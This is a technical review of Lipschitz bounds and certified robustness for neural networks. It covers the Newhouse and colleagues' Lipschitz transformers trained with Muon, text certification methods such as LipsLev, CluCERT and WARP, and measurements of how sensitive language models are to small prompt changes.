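An optimizer is the algorithm that turns gradients into changes to the weights. AdamW, the usual choice, doesn't control the spectral norm of each change, so a single step can push a matrix well past a limit. Muon, a newer optimizer, gives all the singular values of a change roughly the same size, so the norm of the change never exceeds the learning rate η. Weight decay with coefficient λ can then guarantee a limit of 1/λ on the norm of the matrix itself. Decay shrinks a matrix of norm w by λ·η·w at every step, so at the limit it removes η, while the update adds at most η. With λ = 0.1, a matrix whose norm starts below 10 stays below 10.

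Newhouse and colleagues compared seven methods of limiting the weights. Spectral normalization scales down the whole matrix until its largest singular value meets the limit. Their own method, the spectral soft cap, applies x − αx³ and then x + αx³ to all singular values at once. Suppose the limit is 1 and an update has raised the largest singular value to 1.01. An α of 0.058 brings it back to 1 but lowers a singular value of 0.5 by only 0.0003, while spectral normalization would lower it by 0.005. Newhouse and colleagues prove that, with a suitable α at each step, the soft cap keeps each matrix within its limit under Muon.

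They then trained 1,600 small image classifiers and 800 small transformers on Shakespeare's text, using different optimizers, methods and settings. At any given Lipschitz bound, the best networks trained with Muon had a lower loss than the best trained with AdamW.

### Accuracy at each bound

The Shakespeare model has 2 million parameters and three layers, and it predicts text one character at a time. With a bound below 2, it correctly predicted 60 percent of the characters in held-out text. Its loss was 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a published baseline that had twice as many layers and trained for more steps. Newhouse and colleagues caution that the baseline may not have been carefully tuned. They also had to double the learning rate at each successive residual layer so that later layers trained more than earlier ones, and they don't know why this was necessary.

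A small vocabulary brings the certificate closer to covering other text. With about 65 characters and embeddings of RMS norm 1, the margin formula gives a certified radius of 0.22 for a margin of 5. Replacing a character with one whose embedding is at right angles to the original's moves the input by 1.41, so the radius is too small by a factor of about 6 and the certificate still covers no other text. For the web-text model with a bound of 10, the same formula gives a radius that is too small by a factor of almost 900.

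The web-text models have 145 million parameters. Newhouse and colleagues based them on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small GPT-2-style model to a loss of 3.28 as fast as possible.

| Model | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Loss | Training tokens | Largest activation entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speedrun baseline, no limit | none | 39.4% | 3.280 | 0.7 billion | 148,480 |
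| Modula baseline, no limit | none | 37.4% | 3.491 | 0.7 billion | 1,464 |
| Limit 16, spectral normalization | 10^264 | 39.5% | 3.280 | 2.8 billion | 160 |
| Limit 8, spectral normalization | 10^134 | 36.2% | 3.582 | 0.7 billion | 103 |
| Limit 8, soft cap | 10^110 | 36.5% | 3.567 | 0.7 billion | 292 |
| LipsFormer | about 10^130 | 30.1% | 4.130 | 0.7 billion | 61 |
| Limit 1, spectral normalization | 10 | 21.2% | 5.047 | 0.7 billion | 14 |

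A loss of 3.28 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 27 tokens. A loss of 5.047 corresponds to 156 tokens, so the model with the bound of 10 predicts text poorly.

The model with the bound of 10^264 matched the speedrun baseline only after training on four times as many tokens. The weight limits may not account for all of the difference, because Newhouse and colleagues also removed several features that speed up the baseline's training. An older reproduction of GPT-2 needed 8.9 billion tokens to reach the same loss.

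The closest earlier design is LipsFormer, which Qi, Wang and colleagues (2023) built for images, expecting a Lipschitz transformer to train more stably. It controls the weight norms at the start of training but not afterwards. Luo and colleagues describe it as having a provably bounded Lipschitz constant, but its official code sets ε to zero when normalizing queries and keys, which may leave it with no finite bound. Newhouse and colleagues used a small positive ε in their language-model version, and switching its optimizer from AdamW to Muon raised its accuracy from 22.7 to 30.1 percent. The comparison may still be unfair to LipsFormer because this version, like the official code, randomly skipped half of the residual connections during training. Its bound is also in Euclidean norm, so its exponent isn't directly comparable with the others.

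### Whether the bounds use the actual weights

The models with bounds of 10 and 10^264 both used spectral normalization rather than the soft cap, which comes with a proof. To save time, the procedure estimated each matrix's largest singular value with only two steps of an iterative method that approaches it from below. The estimates were too low, which explains the overshoot of about 10 percent mentioned earlier. A bound calculated from the limits would therefore be wrong, and Newhouse and colleagues do not say whether they used the limits or the actual norms.

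Newhouse and colleagues seem to have calculated their bounds from the actual weight norms rather than the limits. One of their image classifiers has three layers with a limit of 3 each, which would give a bound of 27, but they report 15.2. Their Shakespeare model has a limit of around 2. Weight norms of 2 throughout would give a bound above 1,000 by the formulas described earlier, but they report a bound below 2. For the web-text model, which has a limit of 1, norms 10 percent over the limit in every matrix would raise the calculated bound from just under 8 to about 10.4, close to the reported 10.

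If this is right, the overshoot undercuts the claim that the method guarantees a bound chosen before training, at least for spectral normalization, though it doesn't invalidate the reported bounds. Anyone who needs a guarantee can accurately compute the largest singular value of each finished matrix and recalculate the bound. For the model with a limit of 16, the difference would be large, because raising every norm by 10 percent adds about 22 to the exponent.

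The proof also assumes exact arithmetic, but these models do many of their matrix multiplications with 8-bit numbers. Rounding makes outputs jump between nearby values, so strictly speaking the network that runs on the hardware has no Lipschitz bound. A complete certificate would need a separate allowance for rounding errors.

### Small activations and stable training

The activations of the model with a limit of 1 are provably small, apart from the effect of the overshoot. A 768-entry vector with the maximum RMS norm of 1 could still contain a single entry as large as 27.7. The largest entry Newhouse and colleagues observed was 14.

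For the model with the bound of 10^264, small activations are only an observation on one batch of text. Comparing its maximum of 160 with the speedrun baseline's 148,480 also exaggerates the effect of the weight limits. That baseline squares values inside its feed-forward steps, so a value of about 385 before squaring would produce 148,480. The Modula baseline, which also has no weight limits, peaked at 1,464, and LipsFormer peaked at 61 without any limits during training.

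The evidence on stability is more direct. Newhouse and colleagues removed layer normalization and the other usual safeguards from the speedrun model and adopted the averaged residual connections and rescaled attention. This model diverged without weight limits but trained stably with them. That result is useful for training models, but it does not show how the finished model responds to a changed prompt. The runs were also short, at 5 to 10 minutes on eight GPUs, and Newhouse and colleagues wonder whether training would remain stable at larger scales.

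They ran their adversarial test on the two image classifiers described earlier, with bounds of 15.2 and 7,618.8, and did not attack any of the language models. The classifier with the smaller bound initially gave the correct class a lower probability, but that probability declined slowly as the attacks grew stronger, while the other classifier's dropped sharply.

These classifiers' bounds also imply certificates, which Newhouse and colleagues do not report. Each image has 3,072 input values and the classifier has only 10 outputs, so a bound of 15.2 in RMS norm is a bound of about 0.87 in Euclidean norm. A margin of 1 then certifies a radius of 0.82, compared with 0.0016 for the other classifier. In a language model, the same conversion shrinks the certified radius because there are 50,000 outputs.

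### Why accuracy falls

A small Lipschitz bound may be incompatible with predicting text well. Alternatively, the problem may come from how the bounds were calculated and how these particular models were built and trained.

The weight limit of 1 is a more likely cause of the low accuracy than the bound of 10. The bound looks too weak to explain it, since swapping one token can still change the logits by almost as much as the model's design permits. The weight limit, however, prevents attention from focusing. If every query and key in an attention head has an RMS norm of at most 1, all attention scores lie between −1 and 1, and no token can get more than e², or about 7.4, times as much weight as another. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, a single token gets at most about 0.7 percent of the attention, so the model can hardly look up a name that appeared once.

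The same weakness gives this model a guarantee that its Lipschitz bound doesn't. Suppose someone replaces one token in the second half of a 1,000-token prompt, but not the last token. The calculation, for weights exactly at the limit, goes as follows:

1. Every later position sees more than 500 tokens, so it gives the replaced token a share p of at most 1.5 percent of its attention.
2. The replacement changes the values that attention averages by at most 2p, and the change in the attention weights adds at most another 2p.
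3. The model divides this total of 4p by 3 and then by 24, the number of residual connections. Each layer therefore adds at most 0.056p to the change at later positions, and changes that are already there don't grow.
4. After 12 layers, the vector at the last position has moved by an RMS of less than 0.01.

Under the worked example's favorable assumption about the output matrix, the gap between any two logits then changes by less than 3. If the top token's logit leads by 3 or more, replacing any one of those roughly 500 tokens can't change the prediction, even if the new word is "not".

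This is a real certificate for text, but it holds because changing any single word before the last barely affects the model's output. A model with a loss of 5.047 probably also has few leads that large. In this design, the limit that makes the guarantee possible plausibly also causes much of the lost accuracy.

Sharper attention does not necessarily make the bound enormous. For one token among 1,000 to get 90 percent of the attention, its score must exceed the others by about 9.1, which is possible once queries and keys have RMS norms of about 2.1. If only the query and key matrices had a limit of 2.1 and all the others kept a limit of 1, the formulas would give a bound of about 28 for the whole model. Newhouse and colleagues say that the scale of the attention scores is one of the settings that affect the bound, but they report no run of this kind. For web text, they report no models with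 limits between 1, where the bound is 10, and 8, where it is more than 10^100.

The wide spread of bounds among the models with a limit of 8, mentioned earlier, is further evidence that the calculation and the training method affect the bound. So is a comparison with Newhouse's (2025) master's thesis, *Duality, Weight Decay, and Metrized Deep Learning*. The thesis, which came out two months before the paper, gives bounds of 4, 600 and 10^274 at the accuracies for which the paper gives 2, 10 and 10^264. The drop from 600 to 10 came from a better calculation if the models are the same, and from better training if they are different.

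10^274 also matches the earlier section's estimate for norms of exactly 16. Perhaps the thesis used the norm limits and the paper used the actual norms, but this would not explain the fall from 600 to 10.

None of this proves that a good web-text model with a small bound exists. The Shakespeare model is the best evidence, but it has only three layers and predicts characters, a much easier task. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* shows that small bounds don't prevent a transformer from representing suitable functions with one output, but not that training would find a good language model. For now, the 10^264 bound reflects the method of calculation more than what a language model needs. The 21 percent accuracy seems to come mostly from a weight limit stricter than a moderate bound requires.

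### Larger models

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of the web-text results, a detailed criticism of them, or a larger language model with a bound on the whole network. The files released with the paper, *Lipschitz Bounded Neural Networks*, include the two image classifiers and a Shakespeare transformer but list no 145-million-parameter model. To check the large model's weight norms, someone would have to retrain it from the public code.

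Several groups have limited weight norms in larger models to make training faster or more stable. In *Controlled LLM Training on Spectral Sphere*, Xie, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens while holding the spectral norms of its hidden weight matrices fixed. It matched the final loss of an AdamW-trained model in 19 percent fewer steps than AdamW, compared with 12 percent fewer for plain Muon. Its average score on eight benchmarks was 56.35 percent, compared with 55.26 for Muon and 54.75 for AdamW. They also trained a model with 8 billion parameters, about 1 billion of them active for each token, and again got the lowest loss with fixed norms.

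Xie and colleagues' results show that limiting the norms of hidden matrices needn't reduce accuracy at the scale they tested. But their models keep the normalization layers that Newhouse and colleagues removed, and these layers can amplify a small vector even when the weights can't. Xie and colleagues don't calculate a bound for the whole network, and their results don't show how much enforcing one would reduce accuracy.

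An, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Manifold Constraints in LLM Pre-training*, came closer to removing normalization. They removed the standard learnable normalization layers from a 330-million-parameter model but kept some simpler ones, including one for queries and keys. At the highest learning rate they tried, training diverged with plain Muon but remained stable with fixed weight norms. With each method at its best learning rate, fixing the spectral norms gave a loss of 2.739, compared with 2.813 for Muon. This supports the finding that weight limits can partly replace normalization, but again without a Lipschitz bound.

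Other designs constrain only part of the network. *mHC* (2025) uses several parallel residual streams and mixes them with matrices whose entries are nonnegative and whose rows and columns each sum to 1. These matrices and their products have a spectral norm of at most 1, so the mixing does not amplify changes, even over many layers. The attention and feed-forward steps that add to the streams have no such limit. Newhouse and colleagues mention that Kimi K2 constrains its query and key weights during training to keep attention scores from exploding. Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters, about 7,000 times as many as their largest model, but its constraint doesn't bound the whole network either.

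## Certificates that have been obtained for images and text

A certificate for an image classifier can cover a very large number of other images. In the comparison by Brau and colleagues described earlier, a 1-Lipschitz network had a certified radius of 0.24 around one small photograph. If color values run from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/255, this radius allows one value to change by 61 steps, or all 3,072 values to change by one step each. Moving each value one step up, one step down or not at all gives up to about 10^1,465 images, and the network is guaranteed to give all of them the same label.

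In the worked example, by contrast, the certified region around a prompt probably contained no other text. Researchers have therefore tried other distances and other kinds of guarantee for text.

### Layers that keep L at 1 and losses that reward margins

If L = 1, the certified radius is the margin divided by √2. A useful certificate then needs layers that keep L at 1 and a training loss that produces large margins.

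Any linear layer can reach L = 1 by shrinking its inputs enough, but this also brings different images closer together, which reduces the margins. Many designs avoid this problem with orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without changing their lengths. All singular values of such a matrix equal 1, so the product of a hundred such bounds is still 1.

Ordinary training steps push a matrix away from orthogonality. Parseval Networks, an early method, added a penalty to the loss, which keeps the matrices close to orthogonal but doesn't guarantee a strict bound. Later methods compute each matrix from unrestricted parameters, using a formula that always gives an orthogonal matrix. One such formula subtracts the transpose of a parameter matrix from that matrix and takes the matrix exponential of the difference. For a 2-by-2 matrix, the difference depends on a single number, and the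 exponential is a rotation by that number of radians, so the result is orthogonal whatever value training gives the number.

LipNeXt, which Hu, Hu and Fredrikson published in 2026, scales 1-Lipschitz networks to a billion parameters. Its optimizer moves each matrix only within the set of orthogonal matrices. Brau and colleagues know of no way to do this directly for a convolution, the operation image networks usually use to combine neighboring pixels. LipNeXt instead multiplies the values at each pixel by an orthogonal matrix, shifts values to neighboring pixels by a fixed rule, and multiplies by the transpose of the same matrix. Each step preserves lengths, so the layer is exactly 1-Lipschitz. Size alone therefore doesn't make a Lipschitz bound large, and the language model with the bound of 10^264 was much smaller than LipNeXt.

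A network with L = 1 can still give certificates that are correct but nearly useless, because an ordinary loss doesn't set a target margin. A hinge loss can set the margin needed for a chosen radius. For a radius of 0.24, it penalizes every training image whose correct class scores less than 0.34 above the next-highest class, and adds no penalty for the rest.

GloRo, a method from 2021, instead adds an output that means "not certified." Its score is set to √2·L·ε above the second-highest class score, where ε is the desired radius, so it is the highest score exactly when the leading class's margin is too small to certify. Training with the ordinary loss on all the outputs, including this one, then rewards predictions that are both correct and certifiable. A newer loss, designed for the network BRONet, gives less weight to images whose margin is already well above the target, which leaves more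 of the network's capacity for the others.

Researchers usually measure success by certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly with a certificate of at least a given radius. Brau and colleagues cite measurements on CIFAR-10 in which doubling the training set raised certified accuracy by about 5 percent, so each further gain of that size requires doubling the data again. Training on artificially generated images has raised it by up to 8 percent. Training on adversarial examples, without a Lipschitz bound, has produced a CIFAR-10 classifier with 74 percent accuracy under attack, but that figure holds only for the attacks that researchers tried.

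The certificates for images come mainly from convolutional networks. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with comparable certified radii, and they consider Lipschitz transformers better suited to stable training than to certification.

### Counting edits in a small text classifier

*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) measures the distance between texts in character edits. Its method, LipsLev, certifies a small classifier that reads one character at a time.

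The classifier turns each character into a vector of 150 numbers. A convolution slides a window of ten characters over the text, computes 100 features at each position and sets negative values to zero. The classifier then sums each feature over the text, and a final matrix turns the totals into one score per class. The convolution has 150,000 weights, about a thousandth as many as the web-text transformers of Newhouse and colleagues.

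Replacing one character affects at most ten windows. In each window, the features change by at most the distance between the two characters' vectors times the norm of the weights for that position in the window. The method adds up the ten norms and multiplies the sum by the largest possible change in a character's vector. G is this product times the distance between two classes' weights in the final matrix, and it bounds how far one edit can move the gap between their scores. An insertion also shifts all later text, but the totals don't depend on where a feature occurs, so the shift itself should change them little. The certified radius is the margin divided by G, rounded down to a whole number of edits.

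During training, the method divides each layer's output by that layer's bound, which keeps G at 1 or below. A text whose top class leads by 2.3 then has a certified radius of at least two edits.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested LipsLev on AG-News, a collection of news items in four categories. Their best classifier labeled 74.80 percent of the items correctly, and LipsLev certified 38.80 percent against one edit and 13.93 percent against two. A certificate for one edit can cover as many as 85,686 other texts. They also tried every possible single edit and found that 62.07 percent of the items were robust, so LipsLev certified about five-eighths of the robust items. LipsLev took about a hundredth of a second per item, compared with 29 seconds for the exhaustive check.

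Results on other data varied widely. The best figure at two edits was 1.83 percent for SST-2, a dataset of short sentences from movie reviews, and 75.33 percent for articles labeled as real or fake news, although the news test used only 50 articles. Longer texts were generally easier to certify. Abad Rocamora and colleagues suggest this is because a single character matters less to the meaning of a longer text. Another likely reason is that the scores are totals, so the margin can grow with the length of the text while the effect of one edit stays the same.

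Enforcing the bound greatly reduces accuracy. On SST-2, a network with ordinary training reached 87.2 percent accuracy, but its G was about 129 and it had no certificates. With the bound enforced, accuracy fell to 66.6 percent and certificates covered 7.2 percent of the sentences. Always choosing the same label would have been 55.7 percent accurate.

A certified review may also keep its label when it shouldn't, since two edits turn "kind" into "unkind".

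LipsLev doesn't carry over directly to transformers. Most take tokens rather than characters as input, and a single typo can change how the tokenizer splits a word, so the bound would have to cover the tokenizer too. Transformers that take characters do poorly on some classification tasks. Abad Rocamora and colleagues also note that the known ways to give attention a Lipschitz bound use distances between vectors and are hard to extend to edits. The survey by Luo and colleagues presents only one method, LipsLev, in its section on certificates for language models.

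### Voting over random changes

Randomized smoothing gives a Lipschitz bound without restricting the network. It makes many copies of the input with random noise added, runs the classifier on each and returns the most common label. Each label's share of the results changes slowly as the input changes, because the noisy copies of two nearby inputs are mostly alike.

For images, the noise is usually Gaussian with standard deviation σ. Let p be the probability that a noisy copy gets a certain label, and let Φ⁻¹(p) be the matching point on the standard normal curve, which is 0 for 50 percent and 1.28 for 90 percent. Brau and colleagues cite a proof that Φ⁻¹(p), as a function of the image, has a Lipschitz bound of 1/σ whatever the network. If the leading label has probability p₁ and the runner-up p₂, the certified radius is

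σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

With σ = 0.5 and vote shares of 90 and 10 percent, the radius is 0.64. More noise lowers the Lipschitz bound but makes the image harder to recognize. The certificate applies to the voting procedure, not to the original network. Sampling only estimates the vote shares, so the certificate holds only with a stated confidence, and greater confidence requires more runs.

One can't add Gaussian noise to words, but one can mask some of them at random. Suppose each run keeps four random words of a 20-word sentence, masks the rest, and votes for a label. If an attacker replaces one word, every run that masks this word gets the same input, so at most 4/20 of the votes can change. This is a Lipschitz bound of 0.2 in vote share per replaced word. With two possible labels, a label with more than 70 percent of the votes is certified against one replacement. Two replacements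 can affect 37 percent of the votes, so the label needs more than 87 percent. Three can affect more than half, so even a unanimous vote doesn't certify the label against them.

In *CluCERT*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) adapted this idea to ChatGPT-3.5, which they could query but not inspect. A language model first cuts the input down to its most important words. The procedure then creates 1,000 variants by replacing random words with synonyms, groups the variants by meaning, keeps the largest group and takes a vote.

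The average certified radius was 1.58 words on SST-2, 3.51 on AG-News and 1.16 on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. Masking without synonyms gave 1.24, 2.78 and 0.80. The procedure was about 6.8 times faster than an earlier one that used a language model to fill in the masked words, but it still generates a thousand variants of every input.

The proof doesn't fully support these radii. The radius is measured in changes to the pruned text, but if a user changes one word of the original, the language model may prune it differently and so alter many words. The proof also assumes that each variant depends only on the words that weren't masked. But finding a synonym requires the word it will replace, so a changed word can affect the variants even when the procedure masks it. Discarding variants changes the vote shares in a way that the basic theorem doesn't cover. Finally, the formula includes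 a factor for how often a changed word alters the answer, which Wang and colleagues estimate by assuming independence.

By definition, a radius of 1 covers replacing any word with any other. For the math problems, this would mean that changing "12 apples" to "15 apples" can't change the model's answer, but a model that can do arithmetic has to give a different answer. It is safer to read these radii as estimates of resistance to synonyms than as proofs about arbitrary word changes.

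### Internal vectors and random typos

*WARP* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) certifies only the last part of a network. It repairs a BERT-based classifier after an attacker has fooled it with reworded sentences. The method adjusts one 768-by-768 weight matrix until the classifier labels every sentence in a repair set correctly with a margin of at least 1. Only a simple activation function and the final weight matrix come after the repaired matrix, so the Lipschitz bound is the product of two spectral norms.

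On movie reviews, the median certified radius was 0.211 for DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and 0.016 for BERT, whose repaired matrix has a much larger norm. When both models were tested with perturbations in random directions, labels first changed at 25 to 400 times the certified radius. The bounds are probably loose, though random tests can miss the most damaging direction.

The radius applies to the vector that enters the repaired matrix. All the attention layers come earlier, and the proof doesn't limit how far one changed word can move that vector, so the certificate doesn't guarantee anything about a reworded sentence. In tests, the repaired DistilBERT was right on 69.0 percent of reworded reviews outside the repair set, up from 22.3 percent before the repair, but its accuracy on ordinary reviews fell from 98.2 to 91.4 percent.

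Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, study models of 7 to 8 billion parameters under random changes to the prompt, not changes chosen by an attacker. They apply typos, invisible characters and formatting changes to prompts from classification tasks, and read the model's label from its first token.

Their certificate for a prompt limits the share of random variants that can change the answer. Suppose random changes lower the margin by 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5. By Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution, the drop in margin can be more than 3.16 standard deviations from the average for at most 10 percent of variants. So if the original margin exceeds 1 + 3.16 · 0.5, or 2.58, at least 90 percent of variants keep the answer.

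With this 10 percent limit, Zhou and colleagues could certify between 7.9 and 9.4 percent of prompts against format changes, depending on the model, and between 8.8 and 32.4 percent against text changes. They raised these shares by predicting the average shift that random changes cause in each logit and subtracting it. The share rose from 9.4 to 55.7 percent for Qwen-3-8B with format changes, but only from 8.8 to 13.5 percent for Olmo-3-7B with text changes. The correction usually reduced accuracy on unaltered prompts.

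Lowering a model's global Lipschitz constant forces the average shift down too, because the average shift can't exceed the constant times the average size of the input change. Zhou and colleagues are therefore wrong, for a global constant, to argue that lowering it can't make a model robust if the average shift is large. Their correction is still useful for existing models, whose constants nobody has controlled.

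This kind of certificate may be good enough for everyday typos. But up to a tenth of the variants may still change the answer, and an attacker needs to find only one that does.

### Errors in the certifier

A bug in the program that calculates a certificate can make the certificate false. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler, Syeda and Murray found exploitable flaws in the reference software for GloRo. In one demonstration, the software certified a network at a radius of 1.58 on 98.42 percent of the MNIST test images of handwritten digits, but attacks found more adversarial examples within that radius than the certificates allowed. Tobler and colleagues wrote their own certifier in Dafny, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs that a program is correct.

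Another source of error is the estimate of a matrix's spectral norm. Power iteration, the usual method, starts with a random vector, repeatedly applies the matrix and its transpose, and measures how much the matrix stretches the result. The matrix stretches no vector by more than its spectral norm, so stopping early gives an estimate that is too low.

Suppose a matrix has singular values of 2 and 1.9, and the starting vector has equal components along the two singular directions. After two rounds, the estimate of the largest singular value is 1.96, which is 2 percent too low. The same error in each of 20 layers would make the bound for the whole network a third too low and the certified radius about 1.5 times too large. Underestimates of this kind also caused the overshoot in the web-text transformers of Newhouse and colleagues.

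Gram iteration avoids this by working with the whole matrix instead of a single vector, so its estimates are never too low. Its first three estimates for the same matrix are 2.32, 2.13 and 2.05. Rounding can still cause errors. LipNeXt saves time by using low-precision numbers to keep its matrices orthogonal, and Brau and colleagues warn that LipNeXt's bound therefore depends on the arithmetic of the whole training process.

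The formula for LipsLev appears to have a mathematical gap. For an insertion, it counts only the new character's own vector. But in windows that span the insertion, later characters also move to different positions, where different weights apply. A small example shows the problem:

- The alphabet has two letters, represented by −0.5 and 0.5, and a long text alternates between them.
- The ten weights in the window are −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, −1, 1, −1, 1 and −1, so every full window has a value of 0.
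- The formula implies that one edit can change the feature's total by at most 10.
- Repeating one of the −0.5 letters in the middle of the text changes the total by 13.

The exhaustive check on AG-News shows that the overall figure of 38.80 percent for one edit is not too high. There are too many possible texts to run the same check for two edits. A strong attack with two edits left 46.47 percent of the items correctly labeled, which is consistent with the claimed 13.93 percent but doesn't prove it. If the correct constant were twice as large, the formula could certify only 13.93 percent of the items at one edit.

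### Labels and free text

| Method | Object certified | Distance or kind of change | Model | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-Lipschitz image networks | The image | Euclidean distance between pixel values | Up to a billion parameters (LipNeXt) | Label |
| LipsLev (Abad Rocamora and colleagues) | The text | Character edits | 150,000 weights in the convolution | Label |
| CluCERT (Wang and colleagues) | The pruned text, under further assumptions | Word replacements | ChatGPT-3.5, size not public | Label or number |
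| WARP (Hsu and colleagues) | A vector near the end of the network | Euclidean distance | BERT, about 110 million parameters, with 0.6 million in the certified part | Label |
| Random typos and formats (Zhou and colleagues) | At least 90 percent of a prompt's random variants | Changes from a chosen random process | 7 to 8 billion parameters | Label in the first token |

Among the text methods, only LipsLev is designed to give a strict proof about the text a user types, and it uses by far the smallest model. The methods for larger models certify something weaker or rely on assumptions.

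None of these methods certifies free text. Voting works on GSM8K because each answer is a single number, so different runs can agree. Two essays on the same question almost never match word for word, so no essay would win a majority. A system could take a separate vote on every token, but with 1,000 variants, an answer of 1,000 tokens would need a million runs of the model. One near-tie would also end the guarantee, as with greedy decoding.

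Zhou and colleagues also tried their correction on short answers and summaries. When applied to an early layer of Qwen-3-8B, the correction recovered 63 to 123 percent of the performance lost to random changes, but they give no certificates for the answers or summaries.

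## How sensitive ordinary language models are when measured

Anyone with a language model's weights can change its input and measure how far the output moves. These measurements indicate how much the calculated upper bounds overstate the model's sensitivity, but they can't certify anything.

### Lower bounds from sampled inputs

The Jacobian of a network at an input is the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs. The spectral norm of this matrix is the largest factor by which the network amplifies a tiny change to that input. The Lipschitz constant is the upper limit of this factor over all inputs, so the largest value measured on any sample of inputs is a lower bound on the constant. The constant lies between this lower bound and the upper bound calculated from the weights.

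Another method divides the distance between two outputs by the distance between their inputs. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (Khromov and Singh, 2023) found that this gave worse estimates. The ratio can't exceed the steepest slope on the line between the two inputs, so comparing distant inputs tends to miss short, steep stretches.

The Jacobian method was checked on a toy problem with only two input dimensions. The largest Jacobian norm at the training points, which is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, was 136, and the upper bound from the weights was 389. Sampling a million points across the whole input region raised the lower bound only to 144. The training points gave nearly the same value because some of them lay near the boundaries between classes, where the slope was steepest.

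The gap is much larger in deeper networks. For ResNet50, a 50-layer image classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, the lower and upper bounds were about 40 orders of magnitude apart. The upper bound was around 10^27 even before training. To see whether they had missed much steeper slopes, Khromov and Singh took a smaller network of the same type, picked the 1,000 images with the highest Jacobian norms and blended them with one another. The blends had higher norms, but by less than a factor of 2. On CIFAR-10, adversarial changes to the training images also raised the lower bound only slightly.

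Khromov and Singh conclude that the lower bound is much closer than the upper bound to what they call the effective Lipschitz constant, which covers only realistic inputs and their surroundings. Their experiments are good evidence that the upper bound poorly describes sensitivity at such inputs, but weaker evidence about the worst case, because neither blending images nor attacking their labels directly searches for the steepest slope. The worst case matters because a certificate has to hold for every input within its radius, including inputs unlike any photograph.

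Khromov and Singh also found that sensitivity depends on training and size. In a small network, the lower bound grew 63-fold during training. In convolutional networks, the bounds rose with width until the network was just large enough to fit its training data, then fell. Large networks may therefore become somewhat smoother without enforcement, but they tested no language models and leave that case to future work.

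### Jacobians inside language models

For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, 4,096-dimensional embeddings and a vocabulary of 50,000, the full Jacobian of a language model has about 200 billion entries. Power iteration can find the Jacobian's largest singular value without storing the matrix, but the recent measurements mostly cover parts of a model.

*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) reports exact Jacobians for Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3-14B on 96 prompts, including text in six languages, code and mathematics. They run from each model's middle block to its last block and describe the effect on the next position in the text. They leave out the first half of the model and the output matrix, so they give no lower bound for the whole model.

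The paper fits power laws to the 100 largest singular values, and a power law would explain why random tests can greatly underestimate local sensitivity. If the second-largest singular value were half the largest, the third were a third of it, and so on through 4,000 dimensions, changing the vector in a random direction would have only about 2 percent as much effect as changing it in the worst direction.

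*Chaos in reason* (2026) computes Jacobians for a trained language model one component at a time, because the full Jacobian would not fit in memory. Multiplying the components' maximum stretch factors together doesn't give a lower bound on the whole model's sensitivity, because successive components usually stretch different directions the most.

The proved bound of 1/2 on the softmax in attention is nearly exact. Nair perturbed the attention scores of GPT-2 and Qwen3 on questions about everyday physical situations and found that the softmax multiplied the size of some changes by 0.4999 and 0.4995. The softmax can approach 1/2 only when one token has about half of the attention. Real text evidently produces such cases, so a tighter bound for whole models would have to come from something other than a smaller softmax bound.

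The weights of ordinary models also differ far more than their behavior suggests. *Rank-Aware Spectral Bounds on Attention Logits for Stable Low-Precision Training* (2026) gives the spectral norm of the combined query and key matrices in each layer of four models:

| Model | Average over layers | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.9 | 2.4 | 46.8 |
| GPT-2 XL | 83.1 | 55.8 | 483.9 |
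| Llama-2-13B | 198.4 | 134.4 | 463.5 |
| Llama-2-70B | 584.2 | 264.6 | 1,786.1 |

The bound on attention grows roughly in proportion to this norm when the token vectors are long. All else equal, an average layer of Llama-2-70B would have a bound about 120 times that of an average layer of Mistral-7B. This doesn't mean the Llama layer is 120 times as sensitive, because these norms don't account for which vectors the layers actually receive.

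*Entropy-informed Decoding* reports a 95th-percentile ratio of about 1.5, which gives a crude lower bound on the Lipschitz constant for whole models, since the constant can't be smaller than an observed ratio. The upper bound of 10^264 is for a different model and norm, but the choice of norm can't explain a gap that large.

### Harmless changes to a prompt

A more relevant test for text is to change the prompt in a way that shouldn't matter and see whether the answer changes. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) found in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* that formatting choices such as separators and spacing could shift Llama-2-13B's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points.

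Newer models still have the problem. The 2026 study by Zhou and colleagues covers Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-3-7B, with 200 examples per task and 200 variants of each example. They kept only tasks on which a model had at least 70 percent accuracy with the original prompts and lost more than 1 percent with altered ones. Nine tasks met these conditions for at least one model, giving 19 combinations of task and model for format changes and 16 for text changes. Because of this selection, the results can't show how common the problem is. The study also includes tasks where the changes raised accuracy.

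A smaller Lipschitz constant would be a poor remedy for this kind of fragility. Replacing a colon with a line break or adding an invisible character can change the embeddings as much as inserting "not", even though a reader would find the first edit trivial and wouldn't see the second. A bound low enough to suppress the effect of these edits would also suppress the effect of negation.

Reordering the options in a multiple-choice question raises a similar difficulty. The model should choose the same answer whatever the order, so if the right answer moves from A to C, the letter it gives has to change. A limit on logit changes can't distinguish this required change from unwanted sensitivity to order.

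### Rounding errors under greedy decoding

Rounding changes inputs by tiny amounts. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can affect the result. For example, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 gives 0, but 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) gives 0.1.

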